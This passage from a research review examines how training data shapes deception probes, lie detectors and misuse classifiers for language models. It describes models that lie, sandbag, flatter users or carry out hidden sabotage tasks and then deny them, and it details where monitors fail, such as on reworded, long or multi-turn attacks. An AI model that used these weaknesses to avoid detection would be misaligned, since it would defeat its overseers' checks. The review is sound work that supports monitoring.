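In the other check, they told the model to deceive in each of the 16 ways, using new wording, and tested every probe on every kind of deception. This time they knew that the probe for each kind should detect it best. That probe beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 kinds but ranked in the top three for only eight. Many probes easily detected some kinds of deception, so the probes have a lot in common. For instance, the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies were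 highly correlated.

The model in this second check was still following instructions to deceive, as in the training data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception with spontaneous deception, in which Llama 3.1 70B had a reason to deceive but wasn't told to. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, while those trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception.

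The difference was larger when the probes classified the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, they correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on instructed concealment may therefore not be the best detector of spontaneous concealment. But Luikham tested only one model, and another language model had labeled the spontaneous examples.

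A company that can't predict which kind of deception will occur could run all 16 probes at once. If each one wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 15%. The correlations between the probes would lower that rate, but also reduce the benefit of using several.

### A handful of positive examples

Instruction pairs let a builder produce as many deceptive examples as needed. A company that wants to use real examples may have only a few incidents but thousands of ordinary transcripts. It can train on those incidents and an equal number of ordinary transcripts, or on everything it has.

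Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared the two approaches in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam in a collection of emails from the company Enron, using up to 1,750 harmless emails, and to detect dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark, using up to 340 honest answers. They also tested the spam probes on text messages. The table shows how the results, averaged over the five best types of probe, changed when they used all the harmless examples instead of a balanced set. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

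| Positive examples | Test data | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| 1–10 | MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| 1–10 | Text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| 50–150 | Enron emails | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| 50–150 | MASK | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| 50–150 | Text messages | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten or fewer positive examples, the additional harmless examples clearly helped in distribution. They probably help the probe learn how ordinary emails differ from one another, so that it gives those differences less weight. But recall on text messages fell slightly. The harmless examples were all Enron emails, so the probe may have learned some features of office email as well as those of spam.

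Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance got worse when synthetic examples brought the total to 10 or 20 times the original number, especially when there were very few real examples.

The researchers suggest that the probes began to learn the generator's writing style. Only the spam was synthetic, so that style predicted the label, as it does when one dataset in a pool contains only harmful prompts. Generating harmless emails too might have prevented this, but the researchers did not test it. Some types of probe kept improving with more synthetic data, while performance fell most for the simplest type, which compares a text with the average of each class.

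Spam is easy for a language model to recognize, and Checkervarty (2026) found in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the number of examples a probe needs depends heavily on what it has to detect. Ten examples of a subtler kind of misconduct may therefore not be enough.

### When obedience is the shortcut

Natarajan and colleagues' original instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, which pressures a model to lie about facts it otherwise states correctly. This is worse than guessing, because the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

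In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, so it may be detecting disobedience.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this more directly. They had language models play 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked about facts that the character would deny. They also collected the same models' truthful answers in their normal role as a helpful assistant.

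In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could tell true from false by the prompt alone. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. In a third test, the true answer disobeyed the instructions and the false answer obeyed them. For example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

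| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" with two answers | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest responses in matched contexts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements on two topics | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
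| The same two topics, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers followed the same prompt, because the probe had learned to tell two instructions apart and now there was only one. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A model that plays a flat-earther on request may not intend to deceive anyone, but von Klinski and colleagues counted its false statements as lies because they could still mislead users.

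The last two rows show how to remove the shortcut. The researchers added questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No", paired each question with both "Yes" and "No", and labeled the factually correct answer as honest. In these examples, the honest answer always disobeys the instruction. The topics were still only city locations and Spanish vocabulary, yet the new probe did better on all three tests. The probe trained on the largest set in the table scored lowest on the third test, so a large number of examples did not remove the shortcut.

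The perfect score on the third test is unsurprising because the new examples oppose truth and obedience in the same way as that test. The improvement on the characters is better evidence. In the same-prompt test, adding the new questions raised AUROC from 0.668 to 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and from 0.215 to 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B.

Other shortcuts probably remain. Another probe in the study reads the model's activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4, this probe scored at least 0.99 on the obedience test and on two other tests for known shortcuts, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

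### False alarms and poor transfer

Deception probes also raise false alarms on kinds of harmless text that are missing from their training data. Natarajan and colleagues' original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In an earlier experiment, a similar lie detector had the same problem with fiction, computer code and reasoning questions. Adding fiction to the training data as an example of honesty stopped most false alarms on fiction but not those on reasoning. Developers may therefore need harmless examples of each common kind of text, even if simple facts are enough for the deceptive examples.

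Probes can also fail completely to transfer between kinds of deception. In tests on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one kind (role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging) had a mean AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out examples of the same kind. On the other two kinds, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

Probes trained on role-playing had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging. The role-playing data were open-ended dialogues and the sandbagging data were multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may explain the low AUROCs. Reversing the scores would have made the probes fairly accurate, but nobody could know to do this without labeled examples of sandbagging.

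These results do not contradict Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' success with a 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller models were given responses that the larger model had written, so they were not generating the deception themselves.

### Harmful requests against ordinary ones

Many builders train probes for harmful requests on one dataset of harmful questions and another of ordinary instructions. The harmful set might consist mostly of short questions about crime that begin with "how to", and the ordinary set of requests to summarize, translate or explain something. Because the examples are not paired, these other differences do not cancel out, and the difference between the sets' average activations reflects question form, vocabulary and topic as well as harm.

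In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models, using a set of harmful questions paired with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but they caught only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. A poorly chosen threshold may explain part of the drop.

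The researchers then had a language model make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make a bomb. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. After a second rewrite changed the phrasing, probes trained with Alpaca classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes had clearly relied on the phrasing, although the second rewrite may also have made the requests look more like Alpaca's. Individual words also caused errors, with a false-positive rate of 40% to 80% on a set of safe questions containing alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process.

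When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models themselves whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even on HarmBench and AdvBench. But the probes could fit their training data without using the information behind these answers.

Adding more sources helps only partly, as Fomin's tests on pooled datasets showed. A more direct approach is to cross the irrelevant feature with the label, so that each version of the feature appears under both labels. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Such probes usually train on benchmark questions and ordinary user chats, so the format predicts the label. When Devbunova had a language model rewrite the chats as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests.

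Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, adding the rewritten chats and some conversational test questions. The error on rewritten chats fell to 7.2%. But the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so the probe could have learned to recognize those sources instead of the prompt's purpose.

A builder can check for this kind of shortcut by training a classifier on word counts alone. Wang and colleagues' word-based classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on the same pairs of datasets, and most exceeded 95%. If a classifier this simple does almost as well as the probe, the builder can't tell from the data whether the probe has learned anything beyond wording, and needs harmless examples that use the same words as the harmful ones.

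## Lie detectors and probes trained on more, and more varied, data

Developers who expand a lie detector's training data usually add more examples and more kinds of lie together. Four studies from 2026 come closer to separating the effects of the two. They suggest that more examples help up to a point, and that more kinds of lie help mainly if one of them resembles the lie the detector will be used to catch.

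### More labels from one source

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much a probe improves with more labels from a single dataset. They built six datasets, each with up to a million labeled examples in minimal pairs. One consists of true and false statements of fact, such as which branch of the military a person served in. In another, a user makes the same kind of claim and an assistant agrees. The rest cover policy violations, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmful requests hidden in text that an AI agent reads.

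They trained probes on 20 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. They defined error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. For the factual statements, the Qwen2.5 family of models, and a probe that reads every layer and token, the fitted curve is

error = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N),

where D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and F is a floor that no number of labels can lower. The floor is 0.15 × N^(−0.22), so it falls by about 14% each time the model doubles in size.

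For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the curve gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000, 0.101 with 100,000 and 0.097 with a million, just above the floor of 0.096. The last 900,000 labels reduce the error by only 0.004. The measured errors differ from the curve by about 0.03 on average.

Larger models have a lower floor and get close to it with fewer labels. The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, and the largest needed about 240. Getting 90% of the way takes nine times as many labels, or about 74,000 for the smallest model and 2,200 for the largest.

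The number of labels a probe needs also depends heavily on what it has to detect. The table gives the number needed for an AUROC of 0.90.

| Dataset | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| Agreement with false claims | over a million | 3,000 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | over a million | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| False statements | over a million | over a million | 2,900 |
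| Jailbreaks | over a million | over a million | 20,000 |
| Policy violations | over a million | 220,000 | 88,000 |

All of these results come from tests on held-out examples from the same dataset. Wu and Wei held out some kinds of fact, such as who is married to whom, when testing on the factual statements, but only individual pairs when testing on the harmful requests. The curves therefore show when more labels stop helping in distribution, but not whether the gains carry over to other datasets.

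The last 900,000 labels could even make a probe worse elsewhere, because a large dataset can teach it cues that are too faint to learn from a small one. While a language model wrote pairs of harmful and harmless requests, Wu and Wei counted the words that appeared in only one request of a pair, so that later pairs could use them in the opposite kind of request. They also edited many finished pairs. Even so, pairs with "never" in only the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it in only the harmless request by 7,377, or 1.4% of all pairs. That difference is far too small to matter in a sample of 100 labels, but perhaps large enough for a probe to learn from in a million.

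A curve that flattens early may also mean that the probe relies on a shortcut. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that counted only words and word pairs had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. With just 32 labels, a probe had a median AUROC of 0.90 on the same datasets. A builder who plotted only the probe's curve might conclude that the task was easy and needed no more data.

### More examples, tested on sabotage

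Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their lie-detection probes on transcripts much less like the training data. Each transcript in their dataset, FIBS, ends with a reply that may or may not contain a statement the model should know to be false. In about three quarters of the transcripts, the model first gives an honest or deceptive answer. The user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No". All four combinations of answer and reply occur, so the probe can't detect lies by checking only whether the first answer was deceptive or only whether the reply was "No".

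For the test, AI agents carried out ordinary tasks with software tools. In half the runs, their instructions also included a hidden task the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". A false "No" should score higher than a true "Yes". They used 14 scenarios and planned 700 runs for each model.

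Detection improved up to the largest training set, of 152,980 examples. The researchers compared it with a set of 39,000 for four types of probe on three large open models: Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. AUROC rose in all 12 cases, and in nine of them the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero. Eleven gains were between 0.0005 and 0.026, and the other, for one type of probe on Kimi K3, was 0.175. The researchers drew only one sample of 39,000 examples for that model, so the large gain may partly reflect one unlucky training run.

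Small gains can still matter when the AUROC is already high. The best probe reached 0.987. For a probe that started at 0.980, a gain of 0.007 would close about a third of the gap to a perfect score of 1.

### The same number of examples from more families

The larger training sets contained more examples from the same 28 families, so the gains came from quantity. To measure the effect of variety, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and varied the number of families they came from. The chest X-ray study similarly added a hospital while keeping the number of images fixed.

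They used training sets of 3,000, 6,000, 15,000 and 39,000 examples. The two smaller sizes drew on 1, 3, 7, 14 or 28 families. No family was big enough to fill the larger sets alone, and the only comparison they could make at 39,000 was between 14 and 28 families. They repeated every combination of size and number of families with ten random orderings of the families, and trained 640 probes in all on Qwen3.5-397B.

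Training on more families clearly raised the mean AUROC in 16 of 108 comparisons and clearly lowered it in one, by 0.003. Chance alone would produce about three gains and three losses, so most of the gains are probably real. Fifteen of them came from the sets of 6,000 examples, and nine of those fifteen were gains of 0.016 to 0.049 over a single family. Changing the number of families changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 examples and by at most 0.005 with 39,000. With 3,000 examples, the results varied too much between orderings to show an effect.

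Variety alone therefore added little once the training set was fairly large. More data also added little on this model, with a gain of only 0.003 to 0.010 when the set grew from 39,000 to 153,000 examples.

The families may also have been less varied than their number suggests. In 19 of the 28, a question about the model's conduct follows an earlier answer, and the sabotage test uses the same format. A random set of three families has a 97% chance of including at least one of the 19. If the probe must be trained on that format to do well, most of the benefit of variety would come from the first few families, which roughly matches the results at 6,000 examples.

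Adding families also did almost no harm, unlike adding a hospital in the X-ray study or adding some of the datasets in Fomin's collection of malicious prompts. This is probably because half of each family's examples were honest and half deceptive, so an example's family didn't predict its label. Pooling datasets with different shares of lies could still do harm.

### Lies that probes trained on facts miss

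Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much larger effects from the choice of training data. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Most of these probes also detected some of the deception in earlier tests of insider trading, role-playing and deliberate underperformance.

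They then tested the probes on two less ordinary kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials endorsed a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie.

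Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two kinds. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies also failed on ordinary truths, scoring about 0.28, because it had learned to treat true statements as lies. Probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions can fail similarly, by detecting disobedience instead of dishonesty.

A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, which shows that one probe can detect very different kinds of lies. But Ying and colleagues held out individual examples rather than whole domains, so the result doesn't show that varied training helps a probe detect kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on every domain except sycophancy might still miss sycophantic lies.

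According to Ying and colleagues, the 2024 paper *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, found that the accuracy of probes trained on one dataset dropped by about 25% on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data available but warn that no collection is sure to cover the next kind of deception.

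### What determines whether a probe transfers

Ying and colleagues also looked for a geometric explanation of which probes transfer. The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. This treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most. The researchers used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

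similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A) × (w_B · Σ w_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and together. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Suppose the activations contained only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) would rank most texts in nearly the same order, because the second number varies too little to have much effect on the scores. Their Mahalanobis similarity is high, at (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, even though their ordinary cosine is −0.8.

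Across pairs of datasets, this similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It can help explain why a probe failed on a new kind of lie, but it can't forecast the failure, because calculating it requires a second probe trained on that kind of lie. Anyone with enough labeled examples to train the second probe could test the first one on them directly.

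The same study offers a reason why variety could help. Ying and colleagues found several directions that indicate truth in all the domains. After removing these and others that several domains share, they found further directions that each work in one domain and are nearly useless in the rest. Both types separate true from false within a single domain, so a probe trained on one domain may use either. Adding another domain to the training data rules out only the directions that fail in that domain.

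### Training on half the lie types

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the four studies that held out whole types of lie. Researchers working with Anthropic collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings. The models flipped their answers to please users, denied abilities they had, gave false reasons for their choices, or contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere.

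They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer the question "Did you lie?" Each detector trained on about 5,000 examples, half of them lies, from half of the lie types. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small set of weights added to the model, so unlike a probe, it changes how the model processes the text.

The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Training on one lie type did not transfer to the others, and combining several types did not solve this. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, so the poor transfer was not due to a lack of data on the trained types.

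How well the lie detectors transferred depended on how similar the types of lie were on the surface. A detector trained on cases where a model denied it could draw with text characters worked well on cases where a model deliberately played bad chess, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on other forms of sycophancy. But detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-playing, and those trained on other types of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance.

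Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers just asked it about the transcript, while Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the lie type and the wording. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found something similar in another test, on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Their most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 on these denials. A method that compared how likely the model was to admit a lie with how likely it was to deny one scored 0.913. On the sabotage test, though, the best probes caught more than this method at a 1% false-positive rate.

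### Wrong labels

Lie detection has an unusual labeling problem, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using cases where the transcript or common knowledge establishes the truth, and estimated that 0.74% of their labels were wrong. Hopkins and colleagues had to infer what each model believed. When GPT-5 reviewed their original labels, about 25% changed, including 46% of those for "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently if the message appears to be its own.

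Random labeling errors can't explain the poor transfer. If a test set has equal numbers of lies and honest answers and a random share ρ of its labels is wrong, even a perfect detector will have an AUROC of only 1 − ρ. With a quarter of the labels wrong, no detector could reliably score above 0.75 on any lie type, but these detectors reached 0.95 on the types they had trained on.

Systematic errors are a better explanation. If the labels for sycophancy mark every agreement with the user as a lie, a detector can score very well by learning to recognize agreement, which won't help it detect a false excuse or a hidden ability. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of their sycophancy cases may have been reflexes rather than lies, and that a model playing a spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role.

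They also suggest that a model may not know why it gave some answers. In one setting, the model picked the wrong option because a star marked it, then gave an unrelated justification. If nothing inside the model connects the star to the explanation, training the detector on more examples won't help, because there is no lie to detect.

### More complex probes and larger models

How much data a probe can use depends partly on its design. Wu and Wei compared the probe that reads all layers and tokens with a simple one that reads a single token at one layer. On the factual statements, the simple probe was better with few labels, by up to 0.28 in AUROC. The complex probe overtook it at about 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the others. A developer who tried only the complex probe on a few hundred examples could wrongly blame its poor performance entirely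 on the small dataset.

The advantage came from using more of the activations. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a small neural network but still used only the single token, AUROC barely changed, even with a million labels.

On the sabotage test, the best design differed between models. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for probes trained on the full FIBS training set.

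| Type of probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Small neural network, one token | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Summary of activations across layers and tokens | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Small transformer across layers and tokens | 61.2% | 29.9% |

With the same training data, the more complex probes did much better on Kimi K3 and clearly worse on Nemotron-3 Ultra. These differences are large compared with the effect of adding families, but Hollinsworth and colleagues measured that effect only in AUROC, which can hide changes in recall.

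The size of the monitored model matters too. Every FIBS probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family, which agrees with the lower floors that Wu and Wei found in larger models. But size alone probably doesn't explain why the fine-tuned detectors failed. On Qwen3.5-27B, which is about as large as the biggest Gemma 3 model, one FIBS probe caught about 75% of the sabotage steps at a 1% false-positive rate. The two models come from different generations, so this comparison is rough.

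Training a model to be a chat assistant can also change how well probes transfer. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Wu and Wei found that probes had lower errors on held-out factual statements in chat versions of Qwen2.5 than in the originals. Chat training can therefore make a probe look better in distribution while making it worse at catching a different kind of lie.

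### How new the test really was

The studies' results differ most on transfer. FIBS probes worked on sabotage, which their training data did not contain, while fine-tuned detectors failed on lie types from the same collection. Part of the reason may be that the sabotage test was closer to the training data than it appears. The probe had to recognize a false "No" to a question about the model's conduct, rather than the sabotage itself, and most of its training examples ended with a question and answer of that kind.

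This could also explain why results on sycophancy differ. In one FIBS test, the model answered a question, then saw a hint that pointed to another answer, and sometimes switched. Probes trained on ordinary truths failed on a similar test, but the most complex FIBS probe detected the switches almost perfectly in all but the smallest models. However, the researchers first asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and the probe scored that reply rather than the switched answer alone. Asking the question may have led the model to tell a kind of lie more familiar to the probe.

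Hopkins and colleagues also asked a question, so asking one can't be enough by itself. Each of their lie types had a recognizable form, such as agreeing with a user or claiming to be incapable, and the detectors seem to have learned those forms. In FIBS, the researchers combined honest and deceptive first answers with honest and deceptive replies, which made such simple cues less useful. This reduced the irrelevant differences between lies and honest answers, and may have mattered more than having 28 families.

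Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could take the 12 settings from the fine-tuning study, add examples of honest agreement and honest claims of inability, and train detectors on one, three or six types of lie, keeping the total number of examples the same. If the detectors then caught the types left out of training, the original failure would have come from how the examples were matched. If they still failed, a builder would need examples of each kind of lie that matters, or a larger model to read the transcripts.

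## Training data behind monitors in use

Companies that build monitors for real users often change the training data, the design and the threshold together, because improving the monitor matters more to them than knowing which change improved it. Their reports describe the data they chose, but only a few of their experiments isolate the effect of a single choice.

### Written rules that generate the examples

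Anthropic generates most of its classifiers' training data from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which it calls a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a version for chemical weapons. The harmful side of the list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the harmless side includes school chemistry and common medicines. The method has four steps:

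1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on the list.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to those requests.
3. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
4. Automatic procedures translate, paraphrase and reformat the examples, and disguise some of them in ways that users have tried in order to get past safeguards.

The developers also add a pool of harmless texts collected from contractors.

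The classifier has to recognize a request about chemical weapons in many languages and styles, but it does not have to catch other harms, such as someone planning a bank robbery. Harmful and harmless examples are both put into these languages and styles, so language and style should not predict the label.

The harmless side of the list also contains other crimes, such as counterfeiting money. These examples teach the classifier the limits of what it should flag, which Martin and Roger's cyber monitor never learned. Classifiers built from a model with ordinary safety training did worse than those built from the same model before that training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training had already given the model a broader idea of harm, for example that any discussion of explosives is harmful.

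*HaloGuard 1.0* also starts from written rules for both sides of each boundary. Its developers finalize the rules before generating any examples, while Anthropic recommends updating such rules whenever tests reveal a weakness.

### Removing the harmless rules

To test how much the harmless part of the list contributes, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the synthetic harmless examples, leaving only the contractors' texts as harmless data. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%.

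The developers say the synthetic harmless requests help because they show the classifier where the boundary lies. Another possible explanation is that without them, only harmful requests have the generator's style, so the classifier can learn to detect that style instead of harm.

A second experiment suggests that the shortcut is not the whole explanation. The developers removed one group of categories treated as harmless at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, or harm unrelated to chemistry. Performance fell in each case, especially for the classifier that reads answers, even though the remaining groups still included harmless text from the generator.

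### More examples and more variations

In Anthropic's tests of data size, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of the training data and measured the share of attacks they caught at a fixed false-positive limit. Classifiers trained on larger subsets caught substantially more attacks, and using more kinds of variation generally helped too. They tested variation on a quarter of the training data, so the results do not show whether variety helps as much with the full set.

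Attacks written by an automated system improved an early prototype when included in its training data. The developers dropped the automated data for the chemical-weapons classifier because, in preliminary experiments, the system's supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier. They advise other builders to check that generated attacks actually produce harmful answers, but note that they did not test all their recommendations in controlled experiments.

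The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later classifiers, which had a narrower target, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the developers had also written more harmless rules, added data and variations, reset the thresholds and changed the underlying model. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. This suggests that a narrower target reduces false alarms, but the two improved systems may have differed in other ways.

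### Cheaper monitors from the same data

Running a separate classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic also looked for ways to reuse activations from the model being guarded. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 prompts from an early version of the same synthetic data. Half were requests for information about biological weapons and half were harmless. The tests included new variations and 2,500 prompts from people who had successfully attacked other Anthropic models.

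Retraining only the last layer of the large model worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses a quarter of the large model's compute. A linear probe added almost no compute and matched a separate classifier that uses about 2% of the large model's compute.

The version with one retrained layer would have looked poor on validation data, because its loss on familiar examples was similar to that of much smaller models. But it did far better than those models on the unfamiliar tests. Cunningham and colleagues think the large model's representations helped it generalize.

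They did not vary the amount of data, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did in a later Anthropic project, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their linear probe was trained on about a quarter of their dataset, and more examples did not improve it. This is compatible with the gains from more data in the 2025 experiments, because those classifiers were whole language models with far more weights to adjust. It also fits Wu and Wei's finding that probes on large models approach their best performance with relatively few labels.

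### What changed in 2026

The 2026 version kept the method for generating data and mainly changed what the classifier reads. The earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The 2026 version replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request, so it can catch an answer that looks harmful only in context. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training for this, because their ordinary request classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

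Paid outside testers looked for serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system combines a probe with an exchange classifier.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
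| Small classifier followed by a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on one discovery, which is little evidence. At the first system's rate, testers would expect about 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries occur independently, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

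Anthropic reports that the final system's refusal rate of 0.050% is 87% lower than the 0.38% published for the original classifiers in 2025. It is about 32% lower than the 0.073% for the newer implementation of the old design. Neither comparison shows an effect of the training data. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding data that better represents real traffic and generating examples near the boundary.

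### New data or a new design for Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini comes closest to separating the effect of data from that of design. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect cyber misuse on only 3,175 examples, drawn from sources including user traffic, requests curated by security experts and synthetic conversations. Some of the harmless examples were legitimate security questions that resembled attacks.

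The probes then had to handle prompts of up to about a million tokens. A 100-token request makes up a tenth of a 1,000-token prompt but only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token one, so averaging over the tokens can hide it. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but the rest of a very long prompt can still outweigh the request.

Kramár and colleagues tried two solutions. One added long prompts to the training data. The other redesigned the probe to take a weighted average within every window of ten neighboring tokens and use the highest result. In the table, "reworded attacks" are requests that a language model rewrote as stories.

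| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Redesigned probe, short training prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

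Either redesigning the monitor or training it on long prompts made it work on long prompts, but training on them cost 22 times as much. The redesign let the developers keep the narrower training set, though they still needed long prompts to discover the problem and check the solution. An automated search that found another successful design also used some long prompts to compare candidate designs.

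Neither solution helped much with the other unfamiliar inputs. The probes still missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, perhaps partly because the training set contained only 41 such attacks.

A design change can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Cunningham and colleagues improved their bioweapons probe without retraining it by using the highest moving average of its token scores instead of the overall average. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe with the same change missed 1.7% of long attacks instead of 99.1%, but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts instead of 0.5%. A longer text has more passages that could score high by chance.

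### Passing uncertain cases to a second monitor

Both companies use probes in a cascade, where a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and passes some cases to one that needs more. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe in Anthropic's final system passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system refused 0.05%. A probe acting alone at the same threshold would have refused the full 5.5%.

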